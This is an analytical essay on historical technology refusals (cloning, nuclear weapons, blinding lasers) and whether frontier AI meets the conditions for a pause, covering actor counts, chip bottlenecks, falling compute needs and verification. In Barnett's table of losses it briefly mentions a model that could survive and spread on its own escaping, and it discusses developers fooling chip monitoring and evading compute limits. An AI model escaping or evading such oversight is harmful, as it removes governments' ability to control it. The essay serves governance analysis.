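# Why some technologies were successfully refused, and whether frontier AI meets the same conditions

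## What counts as refusing a technology, and where the conditions come from

Refusing a technology means deciding not to develop or use it, and keeping to that decision for years, when some actor could have had it and had reason to want it. Human reproductive cloning is the usual example. After Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in 1996, most countries condemned or banned the cloning of people, and there is still no confirmed case of a cloned child. In the 1990s, the US government also tried to stop the spread abroad of strong encryption, which keeps messages unreadable to outsiders, because it was concerned about crime and national security. It largely failed, because code is easy to copy and the internet carried it around the world. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, lists both cases among many attempts to rein in technology, and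 argues that the attempt succeeded with cloning because hardly anyone wanted it.

If that is right, the cloning ban is a poor guide to technologies that many people badly want, including frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. So it helps to know which features of a technology or its setting make a refusal easier to reach and keep, and how many of them frontier AI has. Researchers have proposed a fair number of these features, usually called conditions or factors, based on quite different sets of evidence.

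### Kinds of refusal

"Moratorium" and "pause" are narrower terms than "refusal". A moratorium is a temporary halt to a defined activity, with or without legal force. In the debate about AI, a pause means temporarily halting or deliberately slowing frontier AI development. Either can become a refusal if nobody lifts it.

The stage at which a refusal applies matters a great deal. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, sort agreements by the stage of a weapon's life they cover. Some, such as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, are meant to keep states from getting the underlying technology at all. Others forbid making or stockpiling the weapon, cap the numbers, or only restrict its use in war. The most important distinction is between agreements not to develop a weapon and agreements not to use it, because a state that already has the weapon can change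 its mind overnight, while one that never developed it would first have to spend years building it.

Refusals can also be local. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of case studies by AI Impacts, a research group that works on the future of AI, gives the example of nuclear power plants, which are far more acceptable to build in France than in Italy. Italy's refusal gives Italian opponents of nuclear power most of what they could ask for, because the risk grows roughly with the number of plants, and fewer plants nearby means less risk nearby. AI may not work like that. If one very powerful system anywhere could endanger everybody, as AI Impacts considers possible, a country that refuses alone gains little safety. Many of the known historical refusals are local, so they are weaker evidence about refusing AI than their number suggests.

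A long delay can count as a refusal even if the technology is eventually built. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of abandoned AI systems, searched a public repository of AI incidents for words such as "scrapped" and "withdrawn", and excluded any case in which the organisation only updated the system or eventually brought it back. That rule is sensible for studying abandonment, but it would exclude too much if applied to history at large, because a technology that everybody leaves alone for thirty years and then builds has still been absent for thirty years. A refusal doesn't have to be perfect either. Scharre and Lamberth treat success as a spectrum, on which even the best agreements have some violators and others work only until technology or politics changes, and Sandberg finds no ban that was completely effective.

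### The claim that whatever can be built will be built

A long tradition holds that refusals of technology are at best temporary. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul compared technical progress to counting, where one can always add 1 and so has no good ground for stopping. But in *The Technological Society* he applied this claim only to techniques taken all together, a qualification that people who cite him tend to leave out. He accepted that any single technique may run into barriers. He meant technical barriers, such as the sound barrier, so he was not conceding that societies can choose to refuse a technology. Even so, the counting argument as it stands does not apply to any particular technology.

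The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its most exact form in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will sooner or later acquire every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The reasoning is that even if nobody funds a certain line of research, general progress brings better instruments and understanding, which eventually make the research so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. Bostrom describes how the conjecture could be false, for instance if people never develop some possible technology although research in general continues. He also points out that obtaining a capability does not imply using it.

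The conjecture gives no dates, so it is consistent with a refusal that lasts sixty years and then collapses. It is also consistent with a capability that everyone possesses and nobody uses. But it casts doubt on attempts to refuse development forever. The mechanism behind it is a practical worry over shorter periods too, because if a forbidden technology gets cheaper every year, more and more people are able to make it.

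Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, makes the more historical version of the case in *The Coming Wave*. "Proliferation like this is the default", he writes in a summary published by Next Big Idea Club. In an extract that Rowe (2025) posted in *From the Page*, he defines containment as the ability "to control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies" at any stage. He would like containment to be possible but sees very little of it in the past. According to a review from Air University, the academic arm of the US Air Force, his evidence is 24 general-purpose technologies, starting with fire, that all spread across the globe.

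*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) makes two replies to Suleyman, and both seem right as far as they go. The first is that a temporary refusal can still matter. Suleyman counts Japan's closing of its borders as a failure of containment because it ended, but it lasted the better part of 300 years, and even a short delay to AI might be worthwhile. The second is that frontier AI is developed under different conditions from the technologies Suleyman compares it to. Electricity and the printing press came from individual tinkerers, while a handful of very rich companies build frontier AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. A handful of companies is easier to restrain than a crowd of tinkerers, but their wealth and the rivalry between states make restraint harder. Suleyman's list also has a problem unrelated to AI. A technology is called "general-purpose" because it has spread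 through the whole economy, so a list of general-purpose technologies could hardly include one that was refused.

### Three collections of cases

The broadest survey is by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it, and covers both delays and deliberate abandonments. The causes of delay include legal uncertainty, bureaucratic infighting and early investment that drew money towards a rival approach. The abandonments include weather weapons and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. In online comments, Maas said his full longlist had about 160 candidate cases, which he had rated subjectively for how strong the restraint was and how well each case applies to advanced AI. He added that many still needed a lot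 of analysis.

So the 160 cases are only leads, and many are not refusals in the sense defined above. Weavers, for example, went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it, so they could not have refused it. The survey is more useful for the features Maas identifies in cases where one actor held back alone. These technologies tended to need a long development with an uncertain payoff and no profitable product along the way, a single institution often owned the whole effort, or the public disliked the technology. Maas finds all of these features absent or weaker in AI.

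AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* studies a narrower set of cases. It defines a "resisted technological temptation" as a situation where an actor could expect to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of downsides that would not directly fall on that actor. This excludes actors who stopped for their own safety or profit. The project searches widely for candidates, picks a promising one and answers a standard set of questions about it, including how much value the actor gave up and what caused the resistance.

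Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts finished three such studies, on geoengineering (cooling the planet artificially), nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value of geoengineering at one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century, and lists eleven other candidates that the project had not investigated. AI Impacts' main conclusion was that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable rules back them up. Its biggest reason for doubt was that nobody knows who could have collected the money. Cooling the planet might be worth trillions to humanity but very little to the company that does it, in which case the temptation was never that strong. "Forgone benefit" therefore has to mean what the refusing actor loses, not what society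 loses.

Harrison wanted to know whether protest against AI could work, and so looked for past technologies whose situation resembled AI's. The comparison covers "drivers", meaning who develops the technology and how much intellectual, strategic, commercial and public value it has. It also covers "motivations for restraint", meaning whether people saw the risk as present or future, whether they thought it catastrophic, whether there had been a "warning shot" (an event that demonstrated the danger), and how much the public stood to gain. Harrison applied this framework to geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, the ozone-destroying chemicals called CFCs, and genetically modified crops, and estimated how far protest had raised the chance of each outcome. The estimates range from 30–50 percentage points for Europe's halt on new modified crops down to 1–15 for Sweden's decision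 to give up its nuclear weapons programme. Harrison acknowledges that they rest on two to four hours of reading per case, which makes them too rough to rely on. The framework is more useful, because two technologies can look alike but have quite different people pushing them, and a refusal has to hold those people back.

### The arms-control lists

Scholars of weapons law have a longer record to work with, and it includes a lot of failure. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, went through nine classes of weapon or warfare, from crossbows and submarines to landmines and blinding lasers, and drew out eight traits that seem to make a ban more likely to succeed, meaning that states both enact it and actually limit their use of the weapon:

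- the weapon causes needless suffering
- it is inherently indiscriminate
- it is not very effective
- other means exist to the same military end
- the ban is clear and narrow
- earlier rules cover the same or similar weapons
- the public and civil society care
- enough states commit themselves, including the ones that make or use the weapon

Most failed bans targeted weapons that were extremely effective and could do something no other weapon of the time could do. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) combines these traits with a similar list by the legal scholar Sean Watts. The combined list has twelve items, and the additions include that armed forces have not yet built the weapon into their operations and that outsiders can identify violations.

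Scharre and Lamberth reduce all this to how desirable restraint is and how feasible it is. To judge desirability, states weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", and military value counts most. Feasibility depends on whether there is a clear line, whether states can in practice stay behind it, whether they can verify that others do, and how many states have to agree. Both depend on reciprocity, since armies in wartime hold back mainly for fear that the enemy will answer in kind. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) adds that agreements are harder to sustain when one party's defection gives the others a reason to defect.

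Sandberg looks mostly at civilian technology and reaches nearly the same conclusion. Bans can work when the necessary infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when small, cheap workshops can do the job, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties are involved. Biological weapons are a difficult case for all of these accounts. They are covered by a treaty that has no formal system for checking compliance, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) attributes this to the mix of governments and private firms involved, the worldwide spread of research ability, and the fact that most of the research also has peaceful uses.

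The lists agree well, but this is only mildly encouraging, because Scharre and Lamberth built theirs on Crootof's and Watts's, and everyone studied the same few dozen episodes.

### The six conditions

Six conditions cover most of what these authors propose.

- Few capable actors: only a handful of states, companies or groups could build the technology within a few years if they chose to.
- Detectable violations: other parties can tell when someone breaks the rule, and can tell soon enough to do something about it.
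- Modest forgone benefit: whoever refuses loses little by going without, whatever society as a whole may lose.
- Visible and traceable harm: people can see the damage and can connect it to the technology and to whoever made or used it.
- Available substitutes: some other means provides most of the same benefit at a bearable cost.
- A strong taboo: people share a sense that making or using the thing is wrong in itself, whatever it would gain.

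The condition about harm comes mainly from civilian cases, in which a reactor accident or the hole in the ozone layer seems to have changed opinion. Of all the conditions, it draws least on the weapons literature, where every technology on the list does visible harm by design.

The conditions used here leave out some items from the arms-control lists. The most important omission is the clarity of the ban, which is mostly a property of the rule rather than the technology. Still, some technologies are harder to ban clearly than others. Any soldier understands "no gas", but Scharre and Lamberth compare "no AI" to states in the late nineteenth century agreeing on "no industrialization". Clarity is therefore considered under detection, since nobody can say what violates a vague rule. Timing is similarly considered under forgone benefit, because armies give up a weapon more easily before they depend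 on it.

The six conditions make refusal more likely to succeed, but none is strictly necessary. Chemical weapons, for example, have proved useful in many situations, yet Crootof ranks the ban on them among the more effective bans.

### How far the cases can be trusted

Any list of refused technologies is probably incomplete, because technologies that nobody built leave few records. Maas points out that people remember the dangerous weapons that were built and the treaties that failed, while proposals abandoned at the design stage get a footnote at most.

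Motives are harder still to establish. Maas warns against concluding, whenever a state gives up a promising technology, that it would never have worked, that the state knew this, and that the state would otherwise have raced ahead. No refusal could ever count as evidence against that reading. But it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and overlook real technical limits. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine and better for touring, though the poor batteries of the time would explain it at least as well. Sometimes even the basic facts are doubtful. Suleyman's examples of containment include the Ottoman Empire's long avoidance of the printing press, which other writers describe as a ban, but Sandberg reports that the evidence for a comprehensive ban is scant.

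The most serious problem with these collections is how their cases were chosen. Even if every refusal in a collection followed a public campaign, we couldn't tell whether campaigns work without knowing how many failed. Harrison chose cases in which there had been protests, and set aside others, such as the American supersonic airliner, where protest seemed to matter less. AI Impacts looked for cases in which people had resisted a tempting technology. Suleyman's list of 24 technologies has the opposite bias, toward technologies that were adopted. The arms-control lists include bans that failed, so they deserve more weight where the collections disagree. But they cover weapons, which states buy and control, whereas private companies build frontier AI and sell it mainly to civilians. Crootof's eight traits also come from only nine classes of weapon, which is too few to show by counting which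 traits matter most, and Crootof does not try to rank them.

Refusing a technology can also create the conditions that seem to explain the refusal. People credit the treaty against landmines with much of the stigma that landmines now carry, so some of the taboo came after the ban. AI Impacts argues that regulation and public opposition from about 1970 onwards led to fewer nuclear plants, which meant less learning about how to build them cheaply, and that high costs then made the plants less attractive. A technology can look repugnant or hardly worth having today partly because people refused it decades ago. Historical cases can therefore seem to meet the conditions for refusal better than they did at the time. A fair comparison with AI has to use the conditions that held when the decision was still open, which are harder to find out.

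### Frontier AI in brief

A frontier AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. A computer uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as text, program code or instructions to other software. In training, a computer adjusts these numbers little by little, first to make the model better at predicting huge amounts of text and other data, and then to improve its scores on practice tasks. The amount of calculation this takes is called training compute. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, working together for weeks or months in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Only a few companies can design or manufacture such chips.

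Producing a single answer with a finished model takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it, and copying the model costs almost nothing. A rule against training would therefore affect a few developers with very large data centres, while a rule against use could affect everyone who has a copy. Training and use are not fully separate, though, because much of the later training consists of running the model on practice tasks and grading the results. A model given more time to compute before it answers also often does better without any new training, so a limit on training compute would slow the growth of capability but not stop it.

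Data centres are easy to see, but it is hard to tell what they are being used for, because they also run search engines, online shops and scientific simulations. According to AI Impacts, someone who starts building a nuclear reactor in the United States reveals their plans early, whereas a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers use the model over the internet, so the company can monitor its use, change it or switch it off. Others publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and modify such an open-weight model, including by training away the developer's restrictions, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A government that wanted to withdraw a published model would be in much the same position as the American officials who tried to hold back encryption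 in the 1990s.

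## How many actors are able to build it

Stopping a technology requires dealing with everyone who could build it, which is easier with five parties than with thirty. Five parties form ten pairs and thirty form 435, and in any pair each side may want to check on the other or ask for something in return. The number of actors matters even more when a refusal fails as soon as one of them defects, because each additional actor is one more that might break the agreement or simply stop holding back.

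### The arithmetic of defection

Suppose each of *n* actors has a 2% chance of defecting in any given year, independently of the others. A single actor then has a 98% chance of holding out for one year, and a chance of 0.98 to the power of 10, or about 82%, of holding out for ten. The chance that all *n* actors hold out for ten years is 0.98 to the power of 10*n*.

| Number of actors | Chance that none defects in ten years |
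|---|---|
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 30 | 0.2% |

Thirty actors could match five actors' 36% chance of no defections only if each cut its yearly chance of defecting to about a third of 1%.

The 2% is only an illustration, and real actors do not decide independently. The same event, such as a war scare or a cheap new production method, can tempt all of them at once. For a given average rate of defection, this makes a record with no defections more likely, because defections cluster in a few bad years. If thirty actors always decided alike, they would have the same 82% chance as a single actor of going a decade without defecting. One actor's defection can also lead others to defect. This doesn't change the chance of a first defection, but it largely determines whether the refusal survives one.

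The yearly rate may depend on the number of actors. An actor with 29 rivals has more reason to suspect that one of them is cheating, and so more reason to cheat first. The number of actors can also change. If it rose steadily from five to thirty over the ten years, the chance of no defection would be about 3%, much closer to the figure for thirty actors than for five.

### Whether one defector is enough

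These figures are all for a perfect record, which many refusals don't need. Each new nuclear arsenal makes the world more dangerous, so if a tenth country built one, it would still be well worth preventing an eleventh from doing so. Some AI risks are similar. The amount of AI-assisted fraud, for instance, presumably depends on how many people have capable models and how much they use them, so a partial refusal would prevent some of the harm.

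Other risks might come from a single system. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could directly cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. If one such model could endanger everyone, most of the danger comes when the first actor defects, and the bleak numbers in the table are the relevant ones.

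How convincing this is depends on whether one dangerous AI system could overcome everybody else, including people with systems nearly as good. If other systems could contain it, the world could tolerate a few violators, as it has with nuclear weapons. Otherwise, the nuclear record is less reassuring than it looks, because the refusal of nuclear weapons has failed several times.

### Nuclear weapons

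In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still hoped for a nuclear test ban treaty. Kennedy replied that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, and that a president in the 1970s might face a world where "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had the bomb (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists nine nuclear powers today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

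Kennedy was arguing for a treaty and had some reason to sound alarmed, but his forecast was reasonable. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, it came from a secret study by the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually built it, though only China and Israel did so by the deadline. McNamara also expected the cost to fall by a factor of two to five, after which many more countries could build the bomb, but that wider spread never happened.

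Most governments that considered building a nuclear bomb ended up without one. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Of these, 16 or 17 launched one (versions of the summary differ) and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. The tenth, South Africa, built a small arsenal and then dismantled it. Maas's survey for Verfassungsblog, which counts 31 to 38 programmes, supports the same conclusion.

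A bottleneck, and a lot of political effort to exploit it, kept the number of nuclear arsenals low, even though more than a few states were capable of building the bomb. Poor countries such as Pakistan and North Korea managed it, and Asterisk estimates that about two dozen countries keep some ability to build one as a hedge.

The main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. The principles of bomb design leaked early, but making the material takes specialised plants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. A government that wants a bomb therefore usually needs years to build one, during which other governments can offer it incentives to stop, threaten it or bomb its facilities. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007.

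The bottleneck also allowed a few sellers to restrain many buyers. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the exporting countries drew up a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under international inspection, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, attributes the spread of the bomb to dealings among suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", who try to stop the trade. The United States and the Soviet Union were the most important thwarters, and Gheorghe warns that the conditions for their success may be eroding.

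The superpowers also discouraged their own allies from building the bomb. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that went without it, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its bloc. A protected state had less need of a bomb and risked losing its protector if it built one. This made bargaining much simpler, since many of the countries most able to build a bomb answered, at least partly, to one of the two superpowers. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to one of them, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from keeping other countries from getting the bomb.

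According to Asterisk, only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have acquired nuclear weapons since India's test. Three defections in 52 years among roughly two dozen capable states is a rate of about 0.24% per state per year, an eighth of the 2% assumed above. The estimate is crude because the list of capable states kept changing. Even at that rate, the chance that none of 24 states would defect in a given decade is only 56%. Non-proliferation has lasted because defections were rare and because it could survive the ones that happened.

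The nuclear non-proliferation treaty also never required the leading powers to stop. It let them keep their weapons in return for a promise, with no deadline, to negotiate disarmament, and the two superpowers still had 57,000 warheads between them when the Cold War ended. A pause in frontier AI would require the leading companies and countries to give up their next advance, which is much harder to ask for than restraint from those who don't yet have the technology.

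### Strains since 2025

Great Decisions (2026), a foreign-policy discussion guide, describes the system against the spread of nuclear weapons as voluntary, because countries stick to it only as long as they feel safer with it than without it. Recent events have given several of them reason to question whether they are safer. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor. In May, the conference held every five years to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement on a final document for the third time in a row.

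Much of the trouble in May was over Iran, which the United States and Israel had attacked. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that American diplomats insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under international safeguards. By November, Iranian members of parliament were discussing whether to leave the treaty (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). Other governments without the bomb may see the attacks as a warning against cheating, or as evidence that countries without nuclear weapons are easier to attack. If they conclude the latter, using force to keep one country from getting the bomb could encourage others to seek it.

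In East Asia, the worry is that if one country acquires nuclear weapons, others will follow. Govella (2026), in *Behind the Headlines*, found that most of Japan's strategic elite oppose acquiring them, but that this could change if South Korea did so or if the United States reduced its military presence. Dang (2026), in *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons*, reports survey evidence that support in either country could rise quickly if the other went first. Most South Koreans already want nuclear weapons, according to a survey listed in Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 9/1/26* (2026). In late September, Japan's defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, called for a debate on nuclear policy "without taboos", though Muzaffar (2026), in *Japan says it's time for 'taboo-free' discussions about acquiring nuclear weapons*, adds that he did not commit the government to anything.

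So far there is only talk of Japan and South Korea building nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty still binds its 191 members, as UN officials pointed out after its review conference (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). But the two countries rely on the same American security guarantee and watch each other closely, so anyone who treated their decisions as independent would badly underestimate the chance that both build nuclear weapons.

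### Counting frontier developers

In December 2026, the three companies with the strongest public AI models are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all based in the United States. Meta and several Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Alibaba, are some months behind. There is no agreed cut-off for this second group, but ten is a reasonable round number for the two groups together.

Some governments and rich companies that have not tried very hard yet could also build frontier AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) described AI development as spread over "tens of firms and countries", and as very different from nuclear weapons in this respect. That figure covers AI development in general, so it is too high for actors that could reach the frontier now, but it may be about right for those that could reach today's frontier in a few years.

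Frontier AI therefore has three, ten or thirty actors, depending on who counts as one. The number could even be two, since nearly all the leading developers are in the United States or China, and Barnett thinks restraint could plausibly be built around an agreement between these two governments, each of which would bring in its allies. At the same 2% rate, the chance of a decade without defection is 67% with two actors and 0.2% with thirty.

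The number of actors that matters depends on who has to refuse. For a voluntary pause by companies, it is about ten, because the three leaders would soon be overtaken if they stopped alone. For a pause that both governments imposed and enforced at home, it is close to two, although there is no reason to expect rival great powers to defect at the same modest rate as everyone else. A refusal meant to last decades also has to stop actors who become able to build frontier AI later.

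AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives a reason to worry less about latecomers. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and when regulation destroys such a cluster, the work usually doesn't just move abroad. Copying is easier than inventing, because the copier already knows the thing works and can often get the design. By AI Impacts' count, only the United States and France developed nuclear weapons independently. If AI is similar, stopping the few developers at the frontier would also slow everyone behind them, because they would have less to copy. This seems right for companies that mostly follow published methods and imitate the leaders' products. The argument is weaker for China, which has many skilled researchers of its own.

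AI models are also unusually easy to copy. By Barnett's figures, the weights of the top open-weight models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Once a developer publishes the weights, there is no longer a small group to bargain with over that model. Publication also gives people who could never have trained the model a better starting point for their own work.

### Chips as the bottleneck

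Several works in Hatz's review treat AI chips as the counterpart of fissile material, and for now the comparison is good. According to Barnett, a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. A handful of suppliers provide the special memory the chips need and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. New manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature, so outsiders can't quickly build a rival supply chain. AI Impacts likewise finds that at several stages of the chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. On this measure frontier AI looks easier to restrain than nuclear weapons did, because a government with influence over a few firms can affect every developer.

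Barnett considers it much easier to track new chip production than to find chips already sold. Smuggled chips leave no formal record. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but the number of chips elsewhere is growing quickly, and the absolute quantity is what matters for a refusal. If 95% of all chips were in monitored data centres, the other 5% could still be enough for a forbidden training run, and that 5% gets bigger every year as the total grows.

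Remote access increases the number of capable actors, because a developer who can't buy chips can rent time on them over the internet from a data centre in another country. Nobody could do this with enriched uranium. But renting also leaves the chips in large buildings whose owners can cut off a customer, which is why Barnett would have governments limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent instead. Whether an owner or an inspector can detect what a customer is doing with the chips is a separate question.

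AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is less "excludable" than nuclear technology, meaning that those who have it are less able to keep it from others. This is plainly true of finished models, but not yet of the ability to train new ones, because the chips are scarce and only a few firms can make them. That scarcity limits who can train a dangerous model only as long as doing so takes a great many chips.

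### Falling compute requirements

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Barnett cites estimates of this algorithmic progress that range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold drop each year in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability.

If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability shrinks by a factor of *r* each year, a 100-fold fall takes log(100)/log(*r*) years. That is 4.2 years for *r* = 3 and 1.1 years for *r* = 60. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would then take 1,000 of the same chips running for the same time. Many more companies could get that many chips, and 1,000 chips would be far easier to hide. If the trend continued, the requirement would fall to a single chip 10.5 years from today at the slow rate and 2.8 years at the fast one. Nobody knows whether it can go that far, but Barnett points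 out that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

A chain reaction requires a minimum amount of fissile material, which physics fixes, so inspectors can look for roughly the same thing for decades. A limit on training compute, by contrast, would have to fall every year or so to keep the same models out of reach, and each reduction would cover smaller developers whom nobody had needed to monitor before.

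AI Impacts expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically during a long pause, as money and talent move to other industries, which would make the requirement fall more slowly. This is plausible because the estimates of 3 to 60 come from years of booming investment. If progress slowed to a factor of 1.5 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 100-fold fall would take over 11 years. The argument doesn't apply to a pause that everyone expects to end soon, because researchers would have good reason to stay and prepare for the restart.

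Barnett does not count on progress slowing by itself, and thinks any restraint meant to last more than a few months would need some restrictions on research. These too might be easier to enforce because relatively few people can advance the frontier. A government would find it hard to gather the best of them in a secret programme without anyone noticing. This advantage would largely disappear once AI systems could do the research themselves.

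### Which losses governments could reverse

*The Closing Window* lists falling compute requirements among fifteen developments that could cause governments to lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett tests each against a plan in which governments would forbid training above a set amount of compute, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory onwards, and restrict research that would undermine the limit. People could keep using existing models. Barnett also rates how hard each loss would be to undo.

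| Area | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Developers learn to fool the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips; governments lose track of new production | |
| Limits on training | | Developers learn to train across many small clusters; restrictions on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need much less training compute, or get more from running a model for longer |
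| Dangerous models | | | A developer trains one; its weights get out; a model that can survive and spread on its own gets out |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody is willing to punish violations | Society comes to depend on AI; AI development spreads to more countries, or the great powers fall out | |

Four of the fifteen losses are reversible, six are difficult to reverse and five are almost impossible to reverse. The last group includes all of the losses involving dangerous models and none of the political ones, because governments can change their minds but can't make people forget a method or prove that no copy of a model survives. Ordinary training already leaves many copies on many machines, and Barnett calls verifiably deleting a model's weights an unsolved problem. A country that trained a dangerous model and then deleted every copy would have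 no way to convince its rivals that it had done so.

These losses also make one another worse. If governments lose track of existing chips, for example, every improvement in algorithms becomes more dangerous because it can be used on more unmonitored hardware. Better methods of training across many small clusters also let scattered chips that seemed harmless work together as something like a large data centre.

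These ratings are one researcher's judgement, without probabilities or dates, and some could reasonably go in a different column. Barnett rates losing track of existing chips as "difficult" to reverse, but also writes that widespread proliferation of hardware might be effectively irreversible. Chips, unlike algorithms, wear out, and they also become obsolete, so if governments kept control of new production, they might after some years regain much of the control they had lost.

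Barnett accepts that nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips would be too many or which model will turn out to be dangerous, and concludes that governments should act before they are sure. For now, Barnett proposes measures well short of a pause: building location tracking into new chips, keeping chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspection later, developing ways to monitor chips, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and starting talks between Washington and Beijing. Barnett says these would cost relatively little but gives no estimate, and chipmakers who lost sales would surely disagree. Still, governments could drop most of these measures later if they proved unnecessary, but it would be very hard to concentrate the chip supply again once it had spread to many countries.

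## Whether violations can be detected

If a government gives up a technology while its rival secretly keeps pursuing it, that government falls behind and gains little safety. Rivals therefore seldom agree to refuse anything important unless each can check on the other. This can work without trust, as long as each side expects that the other would notice cheating soon enough to respond, and that the response would make cheating not worth the risk.

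### What inspectors learn by looking

Arms control is rare, even though most governments could prove they were keeping an agreement by letting foreign inspectors go wherever they liked. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this with a model of two states, one of which could build a new weapon in secret. The other can offer concessions in return for restraint, or respond to the weapon with sanctions, an arms race or war.

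Suppose that a secret effort produces the weapon within a given period with probability *p*. Success ends the deal, because the newly armed state wants everyone to know how strong it is. If the effort fails, the rival still detects it with probability *d*, which also ends the deal. Let *S* be the most that the deal can offer the state for complying, *G* the gain from having the weapon rather than facing punishment, and *k* the cost of the effort. Leaving out a discount for future gains, the state has no reason to cheat if

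(*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)) × *S* ≥ *p* × *G* − *k*

The left side is what the state expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. With invented numbers, if *p* is 20%, *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 2, the right side is 6 and the deal holds as long as *d* is at least 50%. If the weapon is worth 50, *d* has to be at least 75%. The more decisive a weapon is, and the faster a state can build it, the closer the monitoring has to be. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

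Spies and satellites are sometimes enough to detect violations. If they aren't, the state has to let inspectors in, and inspectors looking for one weapon also learn about the others and how to attack them. If they learn so much that their government would rather attack than keep the deal, the state is safer refusing them entry. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to reveal violations, but not so much that it makes attacking the better option, which is the security requirement. Often no level of openness meets both requirements.

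Coe and Vaynman conclude from this that if inspections revealed nothing except whether a side was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The rival would learn of any cheating at once and could respond as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by agreeing. But this assumes that enough openness guarantees that cheating is detected, which is reasonable for missiles but much less so for something that fits on a hard drive.

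The historical cases fit the model well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers, so limits on air forces would have required close inspection. Britain refused such inspection, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low and the Admiralty wanted to keep that secret.

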